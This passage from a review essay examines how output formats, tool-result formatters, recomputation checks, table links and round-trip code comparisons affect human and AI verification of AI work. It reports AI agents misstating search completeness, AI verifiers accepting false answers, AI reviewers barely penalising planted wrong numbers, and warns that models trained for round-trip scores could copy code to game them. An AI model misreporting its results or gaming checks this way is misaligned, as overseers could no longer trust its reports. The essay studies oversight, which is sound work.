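Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so false alarms hardly affect the score. A student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, too many for students to judge with full attention.

A made-up case shows why this matters. Suppose that students with plain text catch 72% of the wrong solutions and reject 13% of the right ones. Their score is

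$$0.9 \times 72\% + 0.1 \times 87\% = 73.5\%.$$

Now suppose that the graph only makes students more suspicious, so that they catch 87% of the wrong solutions but also reject 28% of the right ones. Their score is

$$0.9 \times 87\% + 0.1 \times 72\% = 85.5\%.$$

These are almost exactly the published scores for plain text and the graph, but the sensitivity $d'$ is 1.71 for both, so the verdicts alone cannot show that students became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

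Suspicion is a less likely explanation for the localisation results. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who guessed would pick the faulty step at most a quarter of the time. The increase from 66.1% to 85.2% suggests that the new displays helped, although Zhou and colleagues do not state whether these percentages cover all wrong solutions or only those students rejected.

There are also mistakes in the reported statistics. Zhou and colleagues give the same overall test result, H = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measurements would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. They also report U = 300.8 for a follow-up test on localisation, which is impossible. U counts the pairs of students in which the one from a particular group did better, with half a point for a tie, so it must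 be a whole number or end in .5. The percentages may still be correct, but someone would have to recalculate the tests from the raw data.

### What the new displays added

Unlike the plain text, the new forms also showed the problem next to the solution, summarised the key figures, gave each quantity its own colour and let students move through the solution with playback buttons. The summary alone might expose a number that the model had miscopied from the problem.

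The stepwise version had these aids but kept the reasoning as text. It beat plain text by 7.1 points in verdicts and 13.2 in localisation, while the graph beat plain text by 12.1 and 19.1 points. Stepwise text therefore achieved more than half of the graph's improvement. The fairest test of the graph itself is to compare it with stepwise text, and for verdicts that difference was not significant.

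The input to the model that built the displays also marked the faulty step. The model could therefore have made the error stand out, though the fixed templates left little room for this.

### Six formats from six prompts

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve problems in six ways: answering directly, reasoning in plain steps, making several attempts and taking a vote, writing a plan and carrying it out, dividing the problem into subproblems, and applying a general template for that type of problem. The problems came from school maths, logic, and factual questions that combine information from several texts. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six ways, then planted single errors in some of the solutions.

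Fifty people took part. In the error test, each person saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some of the versions contained errors.

| Format | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty step found | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 people |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 11 people |
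| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 0 people |
| Plan | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 13 people |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 11 people |
| Template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 7 people |

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain steps support checking best, because people raised the fewest false alarms with them and located errors most accurately. But people caught nearly all the errors in every format, and their catch rate was slightly lower with plain steps than with the other five. People raised two false alarms among 26 solutions in plain steps and five among 24 in subproblems, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

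The difference in localisation between plain steps and plans is too large to dismiss in this way. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in 200. However, plain steps had no clear lead over subproblems.

The high catch rates may come from the study's design. By the third or fourth version of the same problem, participants probably knew the answer and could reject a wrong result without reading the reasoning. They still had to read it to find the faulty step, and the formats differed in how well participants did that.

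The larger problem is that the formats differed in content. In the prompt for plans, for instance, Lim and colleagues told GPT-5 to extract the relevant variables and pay attention to correct calculation, while in the prompt for plain steps they only told it to think step by step. They acknowledge that length, wording and detail therefore varied along with structure. None of the six solutions restates another in a different format.

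The planted errors may also have been clearer in some formats than in others. Of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan, none identified the intended kind of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain steps. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in subproblems and templates. The plain-step versions of those questions were all correct, so the false-alarm rates for plain steps and subproblems come from different mixtures of tasks.

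### How far the two studies conflict

Zhou and colleagues tested whether changing the form of a given solution, combined with other display aids, helps people check it. Lim and colleagues tested which way of prompting a model produces solutions that people can check, which is not a test of changing an output's form.

"Plain" text also differed between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues' baseline presented the reasoning in paragraphs, while Lim and colleagues divided every solution into numbered steps. Lim and colleagues' winning format therefore resembles the earlier study's stepwise text as much as its plain text, which came last. Lim and colleagues did not test a graph or pseudo-code, and Zhou and colleagues did not test a plan.

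Readers may do best when each step stands alone and contains one thing to check, which would explain both sets of results. A plan adds statements about what the model will do, and a template adds general rules that the reader has to match to the problem. Both additions give readers more to read and more places where the error might be. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

In both studies, the format affected localisation more than whether people noticed an error. The gap between the best and worst formats was 19 points for localisation and 12 for verdicts in the first study, and 43 and 5 points in the second. A good format may therefore help someone who has to correct a solution more than someone who only has to accept or reject it.

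### The format people like

Lim and colleagues report that people preferred structured formats, even though plain steps worked better for them. The preference was slight in the overall vote, where plans beat plain steps by 13 to 11, but clearer in answers to more specific questions. Sixteen people said plans made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while 15 said this of subproblems and four of plain steps. When asked which format helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 chose subproblems and six chose plain steps. Yet plans and subproblems had the highest false-alarm rates, and people found the faulty step in a plan only 57% of the time.

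Participants judged some things correctly. More of them chose plain steps than any other format as the easiest for detecting errors. They also rated plain steps as the easiest format to understand and the one they would be most willing to rely on.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students gave plain text the lowest ratings and were most satisfied with the graph, so their opinions broadly matched their results. The exception was stepwise text, which was the form students most wanted to use for studying maths even though it had helped them least of the three new forms. Each student saw only one form, however, and could not compare it with the others.

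Ratings like these are often the main evidence for a new display. In *ReTrace* (2025), an interactive visualisation of a model's reasoning improved comprehension and reduced perceived workload among 18 people. These improvements are useful, but they don't show that people would catch more errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. For example, if an AI claims that a maze has a way out but gives no explanation, you have to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI draws the path, you only have to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

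The same drawing is far less useful for finding which of three exits is nearest, because it shows only one path and you would need to compare all three. The marketing managers had a similar difficulty with omissions.

Fok and Weld applied their account to 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, they judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 explanations mostly described how the AI had reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that had influenced it. In 21 of these cases, the team did not outperform both of its members. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so these comparisons are not an independent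 test of their account.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea with mazes. People had to choose the correct exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They treated it as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the chance of a mistake, and go along with the AI when checking is too much work.

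One of their experiments isolates the effect of form better than either study of reasoning. Some participants saw the AI's path as a highlighted line across the maze, and others read the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In medium and hard mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the line. The directions were no better than having no explanation.

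A small follow-up made the error more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. A careful reader could find the crossing from the maze alone, but in this version the software has already checked for it.

Two other results fit the same explanation. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most effort. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other tasks, where an AI's hints failed when checking them took more effort than answering unaided.

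A new format may have limited benefit for school maths, because a university student can often redo the calculation faster than they can study a graph. The benefit might be larger for problems that readers can check but not easily solve.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check, just as loose comments on code raised programmers' confidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested people on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

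Later work with language models has found the same danger. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people given an explanation written by a language model accepted more of an AI's answers and detected fewer of its errors. They did not report trusting the explanation more than the other material they could use to check the answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which used moral judgements about 400 scenarios, found that readers often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion.

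*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using difficult science and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the questions themselves. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, half of which were wrong.

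| What participants saw | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their own figures the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, and a slightly higher sensitivity. The full reasoning did not change the catch rate but made people less likely to reject correct answers. The arguments on both sides produced the highest catch rate, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point lead over no explanation could easily be chance. Arguments against an answer are also new content,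 so any benefit would not come from form alone.

Here too, people's sense of being helped was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When participants called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They may have called the reasoning helpful because it had already convinced them, so these results don't prove that feeling helped makes people careless.

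In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new wording from that of new information, mostly using AI models as reviewers. A language model rewrote solutions as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language. On the same collection of school maths problems that Zhou and colleagues had used, all three styles made the reviewers slightly worse at judging answers. The rewriting model was small and may have silently repaired some mistakes. The reviewers improved when it first compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. On factual questions, reviewers did better when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. In both cases, the new version contained evidence about correctness that the original lacked.

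## Tables, figures and search results turned into text

When an AI agent searches an archive, a search tool runs the query and a piece of code called a *formatter* turns the result into a few lines of text. The agent works from those lines rather than from the database, so the formatter changes the form of the evidence for an answer, not the answer itself. If the formatter leaves something out, neither the agent nor a reviewer who checks its answer against the same lines will see it.

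Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found that a research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute in New York reported the number of documents it had fetched as the number it had found. The institute's digitised archive holds 17,807 documents, of which 4,772 matched a date search for 1920. The tool fetched 20, its upper limit, and the formatter printed "Found 20 document(s)" above the list. An agent that saw only this text could not tell that another 4,752 documents matched. The same could happen with searches for 90 different years.

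### Four kinds of omission

The line about 20 documents left out how complete the list was, and another output misstated how much text had been searched. A tool for finding a word within a document searched only the first 1,000,000 characters, but its output read "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. In one transcript, the word first appeared at character 1,000,072.

The third omission was that page numbers were estimates. The tool calculated them from how far into the text a word occurred, but the output presented them as facts. A code reviewer caught this before release, and Jeffries recreated it for the experiment. The fourth omission was whether a number identified a document or a page scan. The two were numbered separately, and almost every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan, so an agent that confused them got a real page instead of an error message. In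 one incident, an agent cited the wrong item for this reason.

Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each kind of omission, and wrote two versions of every tool result, one with the defective wording and one that supplied the missing facts. Three AI models answered the same questions from each version. In a separate test, Jeffries wrote a false answer for every case, for example that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three AI verifiers then judged the same false answer against both versions of the tool result and decided whether each version supported it.

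| What the wording left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim: defective wording | Repaired wording | False answers that verifiers accepted: defective wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the search | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness of the list | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty of a value | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Origin of an identifier | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

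For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 when the wording was defective and 0 times out of 90 when it stated the limits. Jeffries reports verdicts only on false answers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Verifiers that read such prominent warnings might also reject some true answers.

A very careful verifier could have objected that "found 20" does not mean "only 20 exist". Some agents made this distinction by reporting only what the search returned, which is why no more than 62% of their answers were wrong. But no verifier could have detected the scope error in an output that claimed a full search.

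The repaired wording sometimes contained instructions as well as facts. For an unsuccessful word search, it included the warning "do NOT tell the user it is absent", whereas the defective version had allowed the agent to tell users that the word did not appear in the transcript. A verifier given the repaired version hardly needs to work out what the limit implies. Jeffries acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the facts and the instructions.

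Changing the wording of identifiers made little difference. The user wanted the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number, so the right answer was that no scan number was available. With the repaired wording, only 7 of 120 answers said so. This repair was also smaller than the others, since it changed "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]" without explaining that a document number does not work as a scan number. A full sentence might have helped more, but Jeffries concludes that the software itself has to prevent such mix-ups, for instance by checking what kind of number it receives.

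### Missing facts and the question asked

Jeffries tested whether the verifiers had accepted false answers because they lacked information or because they were poor at the task. The test used 46 false answers that agents had written from the defective wording about scope or completeness. Verifiers judged each answer with and without the missing facts, and were asked either whether it was supported or whether it was correct.

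| Question | Accepted with the tool's output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers rejected all 46 answers only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. Without the facts, they had no evidence against the answer. When they had the facts but were asked whether the tool's output supported the answer, they could reasonably say yes even though the answer was false. Common automatic checks on AI answers also test for support, by comparing the answer with the text the AI retrieved, so they will pass an answer that faithfully repeats a misleading search result.

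A reviewer with access to the code can compare what a tool did with what its formatter prints. Jeffries gave this task to two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Both found the two defects still in the archive's system, and together they found twelve more. Searches using the same instructions also found similar defects in OpenClaw and Hermes, two well-known open-source agent systems. In Hermes, a file search cut off long lines after 500 characters without marking the cut. Jeffries already knew the archive's defects when writing the instructions, so the results show that such searches can find defects, but not how many they miss.

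### Recomputing a number from its data

A reviewer can also start from a finished sentence and go back to the data. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, built a check of this kind for research papers that AI agents write from experimental results. For every number it adds or changes, the agent also writes a *recipe*, a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the raw data. Software runs the recipe after each edit. If the recipe gives $r$ and the paper prints $v$ with $d$ decimal places, the number passes only if

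$$|r - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}.$$

Suppose the paper reports an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe gives 81.8421. The difference is about 2.96, far more than the permitted 0.05, so the agent receives a message with the recipe's value. The recipe must not contain the printed number, and it must read data files that have not changed since the session began, so that the agent cannot invent one.

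To test the check on natural errors, Nguyen and Bagci randomly sampled 300 numbers that AI agents had added or changed while revising papers. People recomputed 122 of them by hand and found 16 errors.

| Check | Errors caught (of 16) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the number among stored results | 3 | 8 |
| Recomputing it with PaperAnchor | 14 | 27 |
| Audit of the finished paper by Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 10 |
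| PaperAnchor and the audit together | 16 | 31 |

PaperAnchor missed two errors because the recipe calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. In one case, the paper reported 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so there were only 12. The recipe repeated the mistake. The AI auditor missed different errors, including small rounding errors and errors in numbers it never listed.

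About two thirds of PaperAnchor's alarms were false. The table makes PaperAnchor look worse than the Opus audit on false alarms, since Nguyen and Bagci chose some of the 122 numbers because PaperAnchor had flagged them. Among 193 numbers that two other AI audits both judged correct, PaperAnchor flagged 24 and the Opus audit flagged 16.

Checking a number by searching for it among stored results works badly because a research project can contain thousands of values, and a wrong number is usually close to one of them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied numbers that exist in an agent's files but that the agent attached to the wrong claim. A check for whether the number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of them. Their own checker is meant to trace a number to the experiment that produced it. When it certified a claim, people agreed in 78 of 85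 cases, but it could certify only about a quarter of all claims. Treating the rest as false would have rejected more sound claims than unsound ones.

An ordinary review is a poor substitute for such checks. Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 recent papers and asked AI models to review them. More than 90% of the reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers found the errors but barely penalised them. Some reviewers may instead have missed the errors, since a review can repeat a wrong number in its summary without identifying it as wrong.

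In another experiment, an AI agent revised 24 papers containing 138 planted errors. When PaperAnchor was available but optional, about three errors per paper remained, as many as without it. When it ran automatically after every edit, none remained, even when the agent was told to keep the paper's results favourable. With the optional check, two other models left fewer errors than the first, and one of them left none. All the planted errors were in numbers with a working recipe, which is the easiest case for PaperAnchor.

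### Numbers linked to table cells

Recomputation uses software to compare numbers with the data, but readers can also do this themselves if the text shows where each number came from. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write basketball reports with a reference to a data field in place of each number. A program filled in the values, and readers could point at a number to see its source. Sixty people checked reports with and without these links. They were equally likely to find errors in both, but with the links they needed 20% less time and felt slightly more confident.

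Each condition had only about 60 judgements of faulty reports, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. A link also may not be enough to expose an error. The researchers planted errors by replacing one reference with another that had a similar value, so the linked field always contained the number in the text. If a report says a player scored 30 points but links to the player's 30 minutes on court, the numbers match, and the reader still has to notice that the field is the wrong one.

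*TableTale* (2026) describes a similar tool for scientific papers, which highlights the relevant cells of a table when someone points at a sentence. Twenty-four young researchers explained and verified claims from two published papers, using the tool for one and, for the other, a simpler viewer that only placed the table next to the text. They left 17 of 96 tasks unanswered with the simpler viewer, but answered all 96 with the tool. Their reading time was also shorter with the tool, at 4 minutes 12 seconds compared with 4 minutes 56. The experiment shows that the highlights made evidence easier to find, but it had no planted errors, so it did not test whether people would notice when the evidence contradicted the text.

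The links can be wrong. *TableTale* adds them to existing text, and in a test on 25 samples, 75% of the links led to exactly the right cells. In tables with more than 90 cells, where readers most need help, the share was 62%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' references were right more than 99% of the time, probably because the model chose the field while writing the report.

Some claims have to be traced to a calculation instead of a single table cell. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot reporting that 31.30% of an online shop's users abandon their sessions before the checkout. This could mean 31.30% of all visitors or only of those who had put something in their cart. Pointing at the number shows the calculation. Of all visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, 67.3% added an item to their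 cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

Law and colleagues tested these links in two experiments with 90 people each. When all the claims were correct, participants rated them as more accurate with links than with no explanation. When some were wrong, participants rated the wrong ones as less accurate with links than with program code or no explanation. These are the desired results, but the software had already checked the claims and marked the wrong ones in red. Participants may have trusted the colour without following the calculation, so the results do not show that the links helped them find errors.

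Whether a statement such as "most regions grew" is true depends on the whole table. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn statements with "all", "some", "no" or "most" into short programs that test them against the data. The programs' results closely matched human judgements.

All these methods start from an existing sentence. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) distinguishes two mistakes models make with tables: citing the wrong value and leaving out relevant information, such as an entire row. A link or a recipe can expose a wrong value, but not a row the text omits.

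### Spreadsheets with and without formulas

A spreadsheet normally displays results and hides the formulas behind them. Many errors are in the formulas, so showing the formulas ought to help a reviewer. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) asked 113 MBA students to look for eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups saw it either on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. A fifth had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

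The students found only about half the errors, and those who could look up the formulas did no better than those who had only the numbers. People with a printout found more errors than people at a screen but took longer, and the screens of the time may have been part of the reason. Placing the formulas under the results did not help students find errors. It seemed to reduce false alarms, but that result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

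A formula shows how the spreadsheet calculates a figure, but the reviewer still has to know how it should be calculated. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an experiment by Galletta and others in which participants found about 55% of the errors. Both knowledge of accounting and knowledge of spreadsheets helped.

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, used natural errors instead of planted ones. Business students had built two-year income forecasts for a company from a written description. Other students inspected 44 of these spreadsheets and found 54 of the 97 errors. Most of the 97 were planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea of what to calculate. The inspectors found 48% of these, compared with 69% of the errors made in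 entering a correct plan.

Software that flags suspicious cells did far worse. Five students who knew where the errors were ran two such programs on the same spreadsheets and counted every flag that might have been even slightly useful. They counted five out of 970 opportunities. In earlier tests with planted errors, similar programs seemed about as good as people, probably because the researchers had planted the kinds of error the programs look for.

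### Figures next to the text

Figures in a research paper often present the same results as the text, which gives a reviewer two versions to compare. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers benefit from having both. Two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 manuscripts from a 2026 machine-learning conference. The manuscripts contained 145 planted errors, such as an abstract that contradicted the results or a sentence that misdescribed a figure. The models received either the text alone or the text with its figures, along with a prompt for either an ordinary review or one that cross-checked numbers, tables and figures.

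| Catch rate | Qwen2.5-VL, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, with figures | Pixtral-Large, text only | Pixtral-Large, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 11% | 6% | 18% | 14% |
| Told to cross-check | 22% | 16% | 25% | 25% |

The models mostly caught fewer errors when figures were added to the same text. Overall, the odds of catching an error were about 1.5 times as high with text alone. In ordinary reviews, adding the figures lowered Pixtral-Large's catch rate for numbers that contradicted the paper's own results from 36% to 20%. Telling the models to cross-check made a bigger difference than the figures did, but with that instruction they still missed 78% of the errors.

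Both models also scored undamaged papers higher when they had the figures, by up to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale for Qwen2.5-VL. The figures may therefore have made the models more lenient, though Alharbi did not measure false alarms.

Newer models may read figures better than these two, which never reliably confirmed an error by looking at the relevant figure. Half the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had not received.

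## Code turned into a description and back into code by machine

In an automated round trip, one model describes a program, a model writes a new program from the description, and software compares how the two behave. Nobody has to read either program. Unlike the doctor's back-translation, this round trip starts with the model's output and compares the result with that output, so it doesn't check whether the original program does what the user intended.

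### From code to description to code

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned the idea into a score for AI models. They took a few lines from a working program and had a model describe them in at most 128 characters. They then deleted the lines, left the description in their place as a to-do comment, and had the same model write the missing code. Finally, they ran the program's tests. The *round-trip correctness* of the original lines $x$ is

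$$\mathrm{RTC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim M^{-1}(y)}\big[\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}, x)\big]\Big],$$

where $M$ is the model that describes the code, $y$ a description it may produce, $M^{-1}$ the model that writes code from the description, and $\hat{x}$ the code it returns. The similarity, $\mathrm{sim}$, is 1 if the returned code passes all the tests and 0 if it does not. The score is therefore the chance that the code survives the trip, averaged over possible descriptions and reconstructions. Allamanis and colleagues estimated it from three descriptions, with one reconstruction of each.

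In one example, the original lines updated a running count of recently seen items, but only once a list of those items was full. Of the three descriptions, one left out this condition and another was false. Only the third led to code that passed the tests, so the score was 1/3. That code removed the oldest item from the list, whereas the original only looked it up. The two had the same effect in that program, so comparing them by tests correctly gave a match.

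A model can sometimes guess the missing code without a description, for instance from a function's name. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score from the original one. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, the score of the best model, DeepSeekCoder, fell from 40.2% to 9.8%, so the descriptions mattered. Gemini Nano 2's score fell only from 18.9% to 15.2%, so most of its successes are little evidence of how good its descriptions were.

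### A score for models, not for single programs

Across seven models, round-trip correctness had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of problems the models solved from human-written descriptions, both on the HumanEval benchmark and on a set of data-analysis tasks. Because the measure doesn't need such descriptions, Allamanis and colleagues could also apply it to 58 real software projects.

But a score that ranks models well may be a poor check on a single program. The original HumanEval functions were all correct, so every failure was introduced during the round trip. DeepSeekCoder's returned code failed about 60% of the time, and in a search for errors each of those failures would have been a false alarm. Today's models would do better, and a longer description would leave out less. Results also varied among the 58 projects, where a collection of textbook algorithms did very well and a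 tool for analysing Python code did worst. A reviewer could therefore expect more false alarms on unusual code.

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) presents RoundTripCodeEval (RTCE), a more recent benchmark in which the round trip must reproduce the original exactly. It uses four lossless compression methods. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaabb" into "a, 3" and "b, 2". In some tasks, models read the code for compressing or decompressing a text and had to work out the result without running it. In others, they received the code for one direction and had to work out the reverse.

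The 15 models often succeeded in each direction separately but failed the complete round trip. With five attempts per task, QwQ-32B, one of the strongest, compressed 58% of the texts correctly by run-length encoding and decompressed 53%. With arithmetic coding, it succeeded on 28% in one direction and 2% in the other. No model compressed any text correctly with the Huffman method. Letting models criticise and revise their answers helped in the first round but hardly at all after that.

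RTCE does not involve descriptions, and it tested open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems. It still shows that competence in one direction does not guarantee competence in the other. A mismatch after a round trip may come from an error in either translation, even when the original code is correct.

### Why agreement is not correctness

A model can turn the faulty Ohio and Texas query into a description, then write a new query from that description. Software can then run both queries on the same customer data.

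| Description of the faulty query | Returned query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All Ohio customers from any year, plus Texas customers who bought in 2025 | Same grouping as the original | The queries agree, and the error goes unnoticed |
| Customers in Ohio or Texas who bought in 2025 | Parentheses around the states | The queries differ, and the software raises an alarm |

The opposite was true for the manager who read the descriptions, who could see the error in the faithful description but not in the one that had silently corrected it.

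Faithful descriptions also preserve a model's wrong guesses about what the user wants. Yuan and colleagues describe a program that filters out records the user expected to keep, and another that returns a substitute value when it should report an error. In the first case, the description mentions the filter, the program generated from it applies the same filter, and both programs give the same output on every input.

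A system called PROOF uses this property deliberately. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, want engineers to maintain software by reading and editing a structured description, so they need to know that the description is complete. They rebuild the code from the description alone and calculate

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{|\mathrm{Pass}(C) \cap \mathrm{Pass}(\hat{C})|}{|\mathrm{Pass}(C)|},$$

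the share of the tests passed by the original code $C$ that the rebuilt code $\hat{C}$ also passes. Tests that the original fails do not count. If the original passes 95 of 100 tests and the rebuilt version passes all 100, because the description silently repaired a bug, fidelity is 100%. It is also 100% if the bug survives. A high score is good evidence that the description has kept the behavior the tests cover, but an engineer cannot infer from it that the code is right, or that the description would reveal its bugs.

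Errors in the two translations can also cancel out. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), on generating code for computer chips, gives the example of a model that designs an adder when asked for a multiplier. If the model that describes the code then mistakenly calls the adder a multiplier, the description matches the request even though the code is wrong. Brislin's "friend" and "amigo" example shows the same problem in human translation.

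If the description repeats the code, the comparison is worthless, because the second model can copy the code and get a perfect score whatever the code does. Allamanis and colleagues consider this unlikely with ordinary models, but warn that it could arise naturally if developers trained models to maximise round-trip correctness. Their 128-character limit on descriptions makes copying harder but also forces the model to leave things out. A longer limit would reduce false alarms but allow more copying.

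Tests compare the original and regenerated programs only on the inputs someone has chosen. For some formal languages, software can prove that two versions are equivalent, but no method can do so for all ordinary programs.

### Programs that fail together

Using a different model for each translation may not prevent shared mistakes. Engineers once hoped to avoid such mistakes through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system follows the majority result. This can make a system very reliable if the versions fail independently.

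*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed.

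If the versions had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, and eight versions failed at once on two of these inputs. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these cases.

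Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the study.

Forty years later, AI systems showed the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies and obtained 48 usable programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs of programs written in different languages, there were 146 in which both programs had failures, and in 81 of these the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

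The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the programs wrongly decided that the points did not fit.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that followed the majority failed on 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. When two programs in a group shared the geometry mistake, they outvoted the correct one.

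In a round trip, the two programs are even less independent, because a model writes the second from a description of the first. If the first program uses the wrong circle and the description includes that mistake, the second will use the wrong circle too.

### Bugs that disappear in translation

Language models tend to produce patterns that are common in their training data. In large collections of code, common patterns are mostly free of bugs, and a bug is often a small departure from one. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, therefore expected round trips to repair bugs by replacing unusual code with more common code. They had nine models translate faulty Java functions into another language and back, without telling the models that the code contained bugs.

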